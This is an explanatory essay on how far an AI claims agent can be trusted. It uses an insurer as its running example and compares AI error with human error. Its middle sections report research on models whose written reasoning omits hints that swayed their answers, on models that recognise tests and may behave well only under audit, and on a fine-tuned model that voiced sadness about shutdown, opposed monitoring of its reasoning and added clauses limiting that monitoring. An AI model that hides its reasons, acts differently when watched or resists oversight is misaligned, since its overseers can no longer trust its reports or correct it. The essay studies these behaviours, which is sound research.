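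The evidence suggests that a more capable model will usually succeed more often, finish longer tasks and recover from more of its mistakes. Recent models are also better calibrated and follow ordinary rules more often, but this may not be due to skill alone, because developers also train for good behaviour. Being better at a task doesn't by itself make an agent respect its limits, as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis. It also doesn't reliably make the agent reach the same decision when given the same claim twice, or identify which of its decisions are wrong.

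How much this matters depends on who acts on the agent's decisions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own. An assessor who reads every draft can work with such an agent. If the insurer wants to remove the assessor or switch to a newer model, it should first test the agent on a sample of real claims, running each claim several times. A newer model could do better on average and still make mistakes on claims that the old model always got right.

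## Whether self-knowledge makes a system more dependable

Self-knowledge might make an AI agent safer if the agent could tell people which of its decisions are likely to be wrong. An insurer that can't predict its agent's mistakes could then check only the claims the agent was unsure about, as a manager can when an assessor admits she is unsure about one file in a hundred. But "self-knowledge" can mean several different abilities, and an agent could have one of them and lack the rest.

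### What an agent might know about itself

If the agent knew how likely it was to be right, it could pass doubtful claims to an assessor, but most models still can't pick out their own mistakes on customer-service tasks. The agent could learn from past audits which claims it tends to get wrong, just as its manager could, without looking inside itself.

The agent might also be able to report its own internal states, including what led it to a decision. This would matter most to a customer whose claim it refused. If it tells her that it refused because the policy excludes gradual leaks, she can pay a plumber to write a report showing that the pipe burst suddenly, but this may be a waste of money if the agent actually refused because of a badly lit photograph.

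The agent might also know about its situation, including that it is an AI system working for an insurer, that it can pay up to £5,000 without approval, and that its letters reach real people. Without this knowledge, it might promise to come and inspect a customer's kitchen. But its situation also includes the people who audit it, and knowing about them could be less helpful to the insurer.

The insurer can compare the agent's stated confidence with its audited results. An agent's reports about its own internal states are much harder to check, because normally nobody knows the right answer. Researchers have avoided this problem by creating the internal state themselves.

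### Planted concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic first published in October 2025. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey asked a model to talk about a word such as "bread", recorded the activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that roughly stood for bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

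Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers among nine released models, noticed and correctly named the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time, but only when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing planted, the released models never reported a planted concept. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported that a concept had been planted before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have worked out the concept by reading its own reply. Lindsey also planted concepts while asking unrelated yes-or-no questions. The model didn't answer "yes" more often, which suggests that planting a concept didn't simply make it more likely to agree.

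In one strange failure, after Lindsey planted the concept of the ocean, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 answers out of 50 suggested that it had noticed the concept. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and stresses that failure is still the norm.

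This alarm would be of little use to an insurer. Suppose something disturbs the agent's processing on 1,000 of its 100,000 claims. With a 20 per cent hit rate, the agent would report 200 of these and miss 800. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but a true false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would still produce none in 100 trials about one time in twenty. At that rate, the other 99,000 claims would produce nearly 3,000 false alarms.

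In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model replied that the word was an accident. But if he also planted the matching concept in the activations that came before the word, the model tended to accept the word as its own. Its answer seems to have depended on some trace of what it had been about to write. This might help an insurer find out whether the agent or an intruder wrote a line in a letter. But an intruder who could alter the agent's activations could also make it claim a line it never wrote.

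### What the model is detecting

Other researchers have reproduced the main result with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found substantial detection in a Qwen model and a Llama model, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials. However, the models often detected that something was there but named the wrong thing, frequently apples.

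*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) may explain why. In Google's Gemma 3 model, the parts of the network that detect a planted concept are largely separate from the parts that name it. Macar and colleagues also found that the ability to detect concepts comes from the later stage of training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that stage, the model claimed to detect a concept about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not one had been planted. Afterwards it gave no false alarms, but at one setting it detected only 10.8 per cent of the planted concepts.

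When Macar and colleagues removed the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. They suspect that teaching models to deny having thoughts also teaches them to deny having noticed one. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that signs of detection similarly faded in the final layers of three open-weight models, just before the answer. Size also seems to help. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), every model tested with more than a billion parameters did better than chance, and larger ones generally did better.

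These results make it hard to dismiss the reports as made up. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) shows that removing the ten most influential components from a Gemma model cut its rate of correct reports from about 84 to 14 per cent on the concepts it handled best. In a Llama model the rate fell only from 69 to 55 per cent, so the reports seem to depend on different mechanisms in different models.

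Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models detect something but doubt that it is an intervention on their own activations. In Lindsey's main experiment, the model's state was unusual in every trial with a planted concept, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these as injected thoughts too. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated text from manipulated activations.

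Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own state as a state. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large could pass many of these tests without doing so. Lindsey's definition includes a similar requirement, and he accepts that he hasn't demonstrated it directly.

The insurer may not need to settle this. An agent that reliably flagged anything odd, including a suspicious paragraph in a customer's attachment, would be useful even if it didn't understand what it had flagged, just as a smoke alarm is useful without understanding fire. But someone would still have to find out what the oddity was, which is the part models do worst.

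It also matters whether the agent knows more about itself than an outsider could learn by watching it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed. In one experiment, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. In another, Song and colleagues compared models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

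If Song's result is typical, the insurer could learn as much by training a second system on the agent's past decisions as by asking the agent. Injection experiments haven't settled the matter, because, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), they have lacked an independent observer who sees only the model's visible output.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit things that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by asking a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when the hint is present, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models used such hints but mentioned them in only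 a minority of their reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports more favourable figures, but they depend heavily on how the reasoning is graded. One AI judge rated the reasoning as faithful in 69.7 per cent of cases, while a second method, which combined keyword matching with another model, gave 82.6 per cent. For hints that exploited a model's tendency to please the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. An insurer therefore could not yet write a single "faithfulness rate" into a contract.

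*Lie to Me* also found that models sometimes acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. Suppose a manager emails the claims agent to complain that payouts are too high this month. The agent then refuses a borderline claim, citing an exclusion in the policy in its letter. If the email comes up only in the log, an auditor who reads only the letters will miss it. If it comes up in neither, the insurer could delete the email and run the claim again to see whether the decision changes. It would need to do this several times, since an erratic agent might change its decision by chance.

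Training might make such reports more accurate. Singh and colleagues describe a study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models could then report those weights accurately, though they may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it. Such recall would still be useful. A claims agent that could report giving photographs twice the weight of letters could tell a customer to send photographs, but it might not detect a claim in which it had ignored them.

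### Knowing when someone is testing it

Evaluation awareness is a kind of self-knowledge that can make a system less dependable, because an agent that recognises an audit might behave well only during the audit. For example, it might have learned in training that graders reward thoroughness on material that looks like a test, without learning to be as thorough elsewhere.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run. Figures from 2026 vary widely, mainly because researchers measure different things. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to estimate the probability that each transcript they read came from a test rather than real use. A model's score was the chance that it would give a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would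 score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and leading commercial models also scored well above chance. For transcripts from some benchmarks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the probability of a test at above 83 per cent on average.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) counted how often models brought up being tested without being asked. Six open-weight models each produced 3,000 outputs on one set of test prompts, and at most 0.2 per cent of any model's outputs explicitly expressed awareness of being tested. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning raised the possibility of a test far more often.

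A model can evidently recognise a test without mentioning it, and written reasoning often leaves out what influenced an answer, so a low rate of mentions is weak reassurance. But a model that can spot tests when asked may not do so while working. The insurer needs to know whether the agent's belief that it is being tested changes its decisions, which neither the rate of mentions nor the model's accuracy at spotting tests measures.

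Mistaken beliefs could also do harm. If the agent mistook 5 per cent of real claims for tests and handled them as if nothing were at stake, it would treat 5,000 real customers a year as imaginary. The insurer could not easily keep the agent ignorant of its situation, because the agent needs much the same knowledge to understand that a payment is final or that a letter will reach a bereaved family. Lindsey suggests, more speculatively, that better introspection could make an AI's reasoning more transparent but might also help it deceive people.

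### Models trained to claim consciousness

An insurer might want its AI agent to sound as if it had feelings, since a grieving customer could find that comforting. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied what else changes when a model claims to be conscious. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious or having feelings. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings while still describing itself as an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences that didn't appear in the examples.

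The fine-tuned model's responses sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. They also expressed opposition to people monitoring its reasoning, a desire for persistent memory and the claim that it deserved moral consideration. The strongest shifts were towards self-preservation, autonomy and privacy for its thoughts. There was no clear change in its responses about having a body or about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

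For comparison, Chua and colleagues trained other copies to claim to be a toaster or to deny being conscious. The preferences of the model trained to claim consciousness shifted broadly compared with these and other baselines, which suggests that extra training alone wasn't the cause. A copy trained to claim to be a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from the others. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions as GPT-4.1, but less. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1, which express uncertainty about whether they are conscious, expressed several similar preferences without any fine-tuning.

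The model's behaviour changed less than its opinions. When a simulated user asked it to contribute to a proposal for analysing AI systems' reasoning for safety purposes, it sometimes added clauses limiting this surveillance. It did so openly, and the user had invited its suggestions. It still helped with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences, and the researchers never saw it sabotage one. It also expressed more empathy towards people. However, in one of the ten prompt settings used in a separate test, the model sometimes talked about wanting unlimited autonomy, which it said it would use to go on assisting users.

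The findings give some support both to Hoel, who fears that a machine that thinks it is conscious will resist correction, and to Graziano, who expects conscious machines to be more cooperative. This support is limited because most of the tests recorded what the models said they wanted. Role-play could also explain a lot. When Chua and colleagues merely instructed the ordinary GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally moved in the same directions, and much further. Its training text presumably included many stories about conscious machines that don't want to be switched off.

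An agent that objects to monitoring would be an awkward choice for an insurer that relies on logs to settle complaints. Before giving its agent a warmer personality, the insurer should test whether the new version still keeps full records.

### Steering and training for feeling

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google and several universities, changed models' claims about their own consciousness without further training. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, they found a pattern in the activations that distinguishes affirming consciousness from denying it, and added it while the model was running, much as Lindsey did with concepts. They call this consciousness steering.

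The researchers asked three small open-weight models to rate, from 0 to 10, the extent to which they had a mind. Steering raised the average from 2.17 to 7.04. The researchers had chosen the pattern and its strength partly for their effect on similar questions, which makes the increase less impressive. The side effects are more informative. The steered models attributed more mind to animals, expressed more belief in God and the supernatural, and gave answers closer to the average American's in a survey of values, hope and wellbeing. Their ability to work out what people believe or intend didn't change.

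Steering made the models more human-like in some ways, but not in how much mind they attributed to technological objects. People rated these objects 1.86 on average and the unaltered models rated them 1.88, but the steered models rated them 6.82. Kim and colleagues suggest that training a model to deny its own consciousness also makes it discount the minds of animals, but they haven't established a causal link.

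Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models* reports that the work had not yet been peer reviewed. Geoff Keeling, one of the researchers, says in the article that he is not surprised a model gives human-like responses when people coax it so hard into a human point of view.

*When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) came closer than either study to measuring whether claims of feeling make a model more accurate. The researchers trained five small models to express feelings, intentions and self-awareness, using 90 questions such as whether the model fears death. Each model graded its own answers, and training reinforced those that scored well. Afterwards, all five scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower on a test of common misconceptions. When a user stated an opinion about the answer, often a wrong one, the models were right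 0.2 to 1.6 points more often, though in some models the gain was no larger than random variation between runs.

However, Ishikawa and colleagues compared the warm version with copies trained to sound cold and mechanical, because further training of any kind tends to make a model a little worse. This comparison shows how warm and cold training differ, but not whether the warm version was worse than the model it started with, which an insurer would also want to know.

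All three studies changed models' statements about themselves. None made a model conscious or tested whether one was, and each group of researchers declines to take a position on that question. The results therefore can't show whether a conscious AI would decide claims better or worse than an unconscious one.

### Whether the claims are sincere

A model's claim about its own consciousness could be sincere in the limited sense that it matches what the model internally treats as true. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, looked for insincere denials. They asked eight open-weight models questions such as whether they had subjective experiences or could feel enjoyment. They also trained classifiers, simple programs that read a model's activations and estimate whether the model treats "yes" as the true answer.

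The classifiers had to distinguish what a model treats as true from what it is about to say, so Kaiser and Enderby trained them partly on questions a model has some reason to lie about, such as whether it knows how to make explosives, and on runs where they told the model to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. The models consistently attributed sentience to humans and denied having it themselves, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful.

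Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found contrary evidence in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They told seven commercial models to focus on their own focusing, then asked what direct subjective experience, if any, they had. The models reported an experience in 66 to 100 per cent of trials. Six of the seven never reported one when they wrote about the Roman empire first instead. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported one in 82 per cent of those trials and in all the trials with no preparation.

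Berg and colleagues then altered features inside a Llama model that are associated with deception and role-play. The model claimed to be conscious far more often when they suppressed these features, and mostly stopped when they strengthened them. This could mean that the model is pretending when it denies being conscious, but the labels on such features are approximate, and suppressing role-play might also weaken the model's trained role as an assistant that denies having feelings. The self-attention exercise may also have prompted the claims, because it resembles meditation instructions, and people who write about meditation usually describe an experience.

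Both sets of results could be correct, because the researchers asked models different questions under different conditions. Neither set would show that a model's reports about itself are accurate. Developers can train a model to deny having feelings until it treats the denial as true, and training on 600 examples was enough to make GPT-4.1 claim to have them. A model might make either claim sincerely and still be wrong.

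*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026), a study of 115 models that credits Claude as a co-author, argues that if developers train models to deny having preferences whether or not they have any, people have little reason to trust what the models report about their intentions, abilities or safety. Macar and colleagues' experiment lends this some support, since removing a model's tendency to refuse made it much better at reporting planted concepts.

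But the insurer can judge each kind of self-report separately. It can check the agent's stated confidence and test its stated reasons, though it can't check whether the agent feels uneasy about a claim when it says it does. If the agent's decisions on those claims turn out to be wrong more often, the insurer should treat reported unease as a warning, whether or not the agent feels anything.

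## How AI errors compare with human error and wrongdoing

People misjudge themselves too. An insurer could answer worries about its AI claims agent by pointing out that the human assessors it would replace, though conscious and intelligent, lose documents, favour customers they like and occasionally take bribes. People don't have to be perfect to settle claims, drive taxis or diagnose fevers, so it can seem unfair to hold a machine to a higher standard.

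Psychologists have plenty of evidence that having a mind doesn't guarantee good decisions, but it doesn't follow that AI is good enough to make them. An insurer that discovers its assessors get many claims wrong still doesn't know how many its AI agent gets right. It needs to compare the two on the same claims.

### Judges, underwriters and claims adjusters

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected evidence of "noise", their term for unwanted variation between human judgements of the same case. In a 1981 study they describe, 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. They all chose prison in only three of the cases. The average sentence was seven years, and sentences from two judges picked at random would differ by an average of almost four years for the same case. The judges worked from short written summaries,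 so sentences in real trials might vary more or less.

Kahneman's interest in noise began at an insurance company. In his account, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), 50 specialist underwriters priced the same realistic, routine policies covering financial firms against fraud. He compared the underwriters in pairs, dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise* gives the example of quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by $7,200, or 55 per cent of their $13,100 average. The typical difference in the study was also 55 per cent, while the company's executives had predicted about 10 per cent.

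Claims adjusters at an insurer did only a little better. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference between their payouts for identical claims was 43 per cent. For example, one adjuster might pay £7,850 for a flooded kitchen and another £12,150, a difference of 43 per cent of their average.

These figures measure disagreement, which isn't quite the same as error. But if the policy entitles the customer to one particular sum, at least one of the adjusters is wrong, and her payout depends on who handles her claim. A consistent AI agent would remove that variation, but it might also value every kitchen £2,000 too low, and comparing its decisions with one another wouldn't reveal the error.

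### People who know better

Some human failures are worse than inconsistency. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked 40 men at Yale University to give another man an electric shock whenever he answered a memory question wrongly, and to raise the voltage each time. The shocks were fake and the other man was Milgram's accomplice. At 300 volts the accomplice pounded on the wall, and soon he stopped answering. An experimenter told anyone who hesitated to go on, and 26 of the 40 continued to the last switch, at 450 volts. Many of them were clearly upset, and sweated, trembled or stammered as they went on.

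Later researchers have questioned what the 65 per cent means. Gina Perry went through Milgram's archive and found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people harder. In Milgram's follow-up survey, only 56 per cent of participants said they had fully believed the shocks were painful. Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that people who believed this were more likely to disobey. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants carried on because they identified with the scientific project, and point out that the prompt most like a direct order was the least effective.

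Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in 2009 but stopped it at 150 volts to protect the participants. At that point 70 per cent were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in a similar version that Milgram ran.

The experiment suggests that ordinary people may go along with something that troubles them when a respected institution asks them to, though it can't show what share of people would torture a stranger. An assessor whose manager wants fewer payouts is under a milder form of the same pressure to comply.

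Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed several hundred American professors for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014) to test whether ethicists behave better than other professors. About 60 per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating mammal meat was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other subjects. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, about the same as the other philosophers' 33 per cent. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors emails that seemed to come from students, and the three groups answered at similar rates.

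Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues, though they reported eating less meat. Neither study can show what ethical training does to a person, because the professors were not randomly assigned to their subjects, and those who became ethicists might have behaved worse otherwise.

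Psychopathy is a more extreme case of doing wrong despite knowing better. Earlier research had suggested that psychopaths can't tell acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that merely break a rule, such as wearing pyjamas to the office. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) tested 109 prison inmates on this distinction, using a version of the task that made good answers harder to fake. Inmates' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they performed, although some individual traits did. This suggests that a person can know an act is wrong and not care much.

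Feelings may still be useful, and this evidence leaves open whether a moral agent must be conscious. Fourteen of Milgram's participants stopped, perhaps because the other man's pain bothered them. But the insurer can't assume that an assessor will act on her conscience.

### The reasons people give

People also explain their own decisions less accurately than they think. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The share of shoppers who chose each pair rose from left to right: 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it might have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

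The shoppers' task was odd because there was no real difference to find, and people may be better at explaining a choice between two houses, which do differ. Still, the result resembles the experiments in which AI models followed a hint and left it out of their written reasoning. An assessor could refuse a claim because of the customer's accent and sincerely believe that she was applying an exclusion.

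The AI agent has an advantage here because the insurer can rerun the claim without the accent. A human assessor can't forget a claim and decide it afresh, so the insurer can only give similar claims to many assessors and look for a pattern.

### Driverless cars

The claim that having a mind doesn't guarantee good decisions therefore holds up well. Whether AI is good enough depends on the job, and driving is the job with the most data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Jang (2026) notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that the biggest improvement on human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

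Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles serious enough to report to the police, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The study is a preprint and hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

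Much of the work went into making the two figures comparable. Companies had to report almost any bump, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people often don't report even crashes that injure someone. The researchers therefore read each incident report and kept only the incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They also compared drivers in the same urban areas and years, and left out freeways, where Waymo didn't yet carry passengers without a driver.

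The researchers couldn't match Waymo's driving to human driving by time of day, type of vehicle or street. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, which may mean that Waymo drove more on slow streets. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 3 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little.

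An insurer that compared overall error rates without accounting for the mix of claims could choose the worse claims handler. Suppose an AI agent makes errors on 2 per cent of windscreen claims and 20 per cent of disputed ones, while human assessors make errors on 1 per cent and 15 per cent. The assessors are better at both. But if windscreen claims make up nine-tenths of the agent's work and only half of the assessors', and the rest are disputed claims, the agent's overall error rate is 3.8 per cent and the assessors' is 8 per cent.

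Injury rates are also hard to compare because many driverless cars are empty. Teoh and colleagues found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, but about half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they counted had nobody inside. In Jang's sample of crash reports from several companies, 28 per cent of driverless-car crashes caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The figure for occupied driverless cars was 44 per cent, and Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Empty seats do prevent injuries, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, but that benefit isn't evidence that the car drives well.

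Fatal crashes are too rare to compare on this evidence. The Waymo cars in the study were in none over about 50 million miles. At the human rate, about 1.1 would be expected, so a fleet that drove as dangerously as people would still have had none about one time in three.

Waymo has since reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. This human rate is much higher than the 1.49 in the IIHS study, partly because Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Yet both comparisons find about four-fifths fewer injury crashes for Waymo, so one choice of method is unlikely to explain the whole difference between its cars and human drivers.

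This is good evidence that one company's cars crash less often than the average driver on the roads studied. No other company publishes enough mileage data for the same calculation. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also warns that the current data collection system couldn't track a large expansion.

### Doctors

Medical comparisons are harder to apply to real decisions. In one study, described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), researchers gave two experienced physicians and o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in 2024, the same electronic records of real patients at a Boston emergency department. They compared the diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of the model's diagnoses were correct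 or close to correct, compared with 55 per cent of the physicians'.

The researchers gave the model and the doctors the same information, but they didn't test everything a doctor does. eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* notes that doctors also weigh risks, order tests and act on details that may never reach the record. In Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), Peter Brodeur, one of the researchers, says that a model could name the right illness and still recommend tests that might harm the patient. The researchers don't think the model is ready to practise alone. Newer models may well diagnose better, but someone would still have to measure what happened to patients.

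*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients much as family doctors do, to work with or without help from a language model. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025, and experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the model and 2.0 per cent of the rest. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, but the plausible range ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial found no clear benefit from the model and no sign that it did harm.

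It compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who didn't, so it can't show how the model would have done by itself. A model working alone can score very differently from clinicians who use it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

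Perhaps the physicians asked the AI poor questions or dismissed its correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test why they gained so little. An insurer shouldn't assume that an assessor and an agent together will do better than either alone. To find out, it would have to try the assessor alone, the agent alone, and both together on the same claims.

### When the same mistake happens everywhere

Comparing error rates leaves out how errors combine. Suppose human assessors would get 5 per cent of the insurer's 100,000 claims wrong and the agent 3 per cent. With one decision per claim, the assessors would make 5,000 errors and the agent 3,000. Now suppose a second assessor decides each claim without seeing the first decision, and a senior colleague settles every disagreement correctly. An error then survives only if both assessors make it. If their mistakes are independent, the second assessor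 repeats 5 per cent of the first assessor's 5,000 errors, which leaves 250.

If the insurer asks the same model again, all 3,000 errors may remain.

| How the insurer decides 100,000 claims | Errors left |
|---|---|
| One assessor | 5,000 |
| Two assessors who make independent mistakes | 250 |
| The model, once | 3,000 |
| The model twice, with the same errors each time | 3,000 |
| The model twice, with random errors | 90 |
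| The model and an assessor who make independent mistakes | 150 |

The last arrangement leaves the fewest errors of any that involve a person, but only if the assessor decides for herself. If she saw the agent's decision first and accepted half of its mistakes, 1,500 errors would remain. Two assessors aren't fully independent either, because they have probably had the same training. If half of their errors came from a badly worded policy that everyone misreads, 2,625 would remain after the second check. Even so, two assessors would leave fewer errors than the model alone unless they shared more than about 58 per cent of their errors.

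Checking every claim twice costs money, and the senior assessor would have about 9,500 disagreements to settle. The agent could still be the sensible choice for low-value claims. A second AI model might help check the agent's decisions if the two had different weaknesses, though the AI judge that excused another AI's sabotage shows that this isn't guaranteed.

A flaw in robotaxi software can affect a whole fleet, whereas one human driver's misjudgement doesn't make other drivers prone to the same mistake. In April 2026 a Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded lane. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, its software detected the hazard and slowed the car, but still drove it into the water. The car was empty and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports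 regulators' estimate that 100 per cent of them had the defect.

Shared software can also make thousands of cars safer overnight. Waymo sent a temporary fix to its whole fleet on the day of the flood, whereas a driving instructor could not correct all of a city's drivers at once. But a fix that doesn't work also goes to every car. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* describes 20 occasions when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, including one after the company said it had solved the problem. In November 2026 regulators opened a further inquiry. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

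If 50 assessors share the insurer's 20,000 water-damage claims a year, one who misreads the exclusion for gradual leaks can affect about 400 of them, while an agent that misreads it can affect all 20,000. Speed makes this worse, because the agent would decide about 2,700 claims of all kinds in the ten days it might take for the first customer to complain and a manager to notice. After a big storm, it could decide far more than that in an afternoon.

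Some AI mistakes are also hard to anticipate because people rarely make them. A manager knows to check the work of an assessor who is new, tired or overloaded, and to look closely at complicated files, but an agent may fail on a claim that any trainee would get right. Similarly, most drivers would remember a police officer's instructions even if something briefly hid the officer from view. The Straits Times describes a Waymo car that obeyed an officer directing traffic and was then involved in a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

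Jang's figures suggest that unusual failures like these are part of a wider difference between driverless cars and human drivers. A smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes involve a single vehicle or a turn across another vehicle's path. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars ran into the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the two were equally common. Driverless cars evidently make different mistakes from human drivers, not just fewer of the same ones, so precautions designed around human drivers may miss them.

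### Whether AI should meet a higher standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan object to asking more of machines than of people. They worry that regulators overestimate how well people can explain their own decisions, and so demand unrealistic openness from algorithms. A judge explains a sentence by giving reasons that other people can understand and challenge, not by describing the activity of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should provide explanations of that kind too, and that a description of an algorithm's inner workings is often less useful.

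This is plausible for most refused claims. A customer needs a reason she can dispute, and a list of the model's billions of numerical settings wouldn't give her one.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that in some situations, including some in automated transport, people should demand more transparency from an algorithm than from a human. That seems right for the flooded road. If a man drives into deep water, "he thought he could get through" is usually explanation enough, because other drivers know how that mistake happens and can guess when he might repeat it. The same explanation would not make clear why the Waymo car slowed down and then kept going. To prevent another incident, engineers had to find out how the software treated water on faster roads.

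The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because customers mostly need reasons, while the people who repair or inspect a system often need to know how it works. Even if an AI agent's letters to customers met the standard set by Zerilli and colleagues, the agent could still need to keep technical records that nobody would ask a human assessor to produce.

How many errors to tolerate is a separate question, and here the case against a double standard is stronger, because insisting on perfection harms people. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 50 million miles of driving would produce about 203 crashes worth reporting to the police. Waymo's cars had 64. A city that banned such cars until they never crashed would be accepting about 139 more crashes over that distance, assuming people drove the same miles on the same roads instead.

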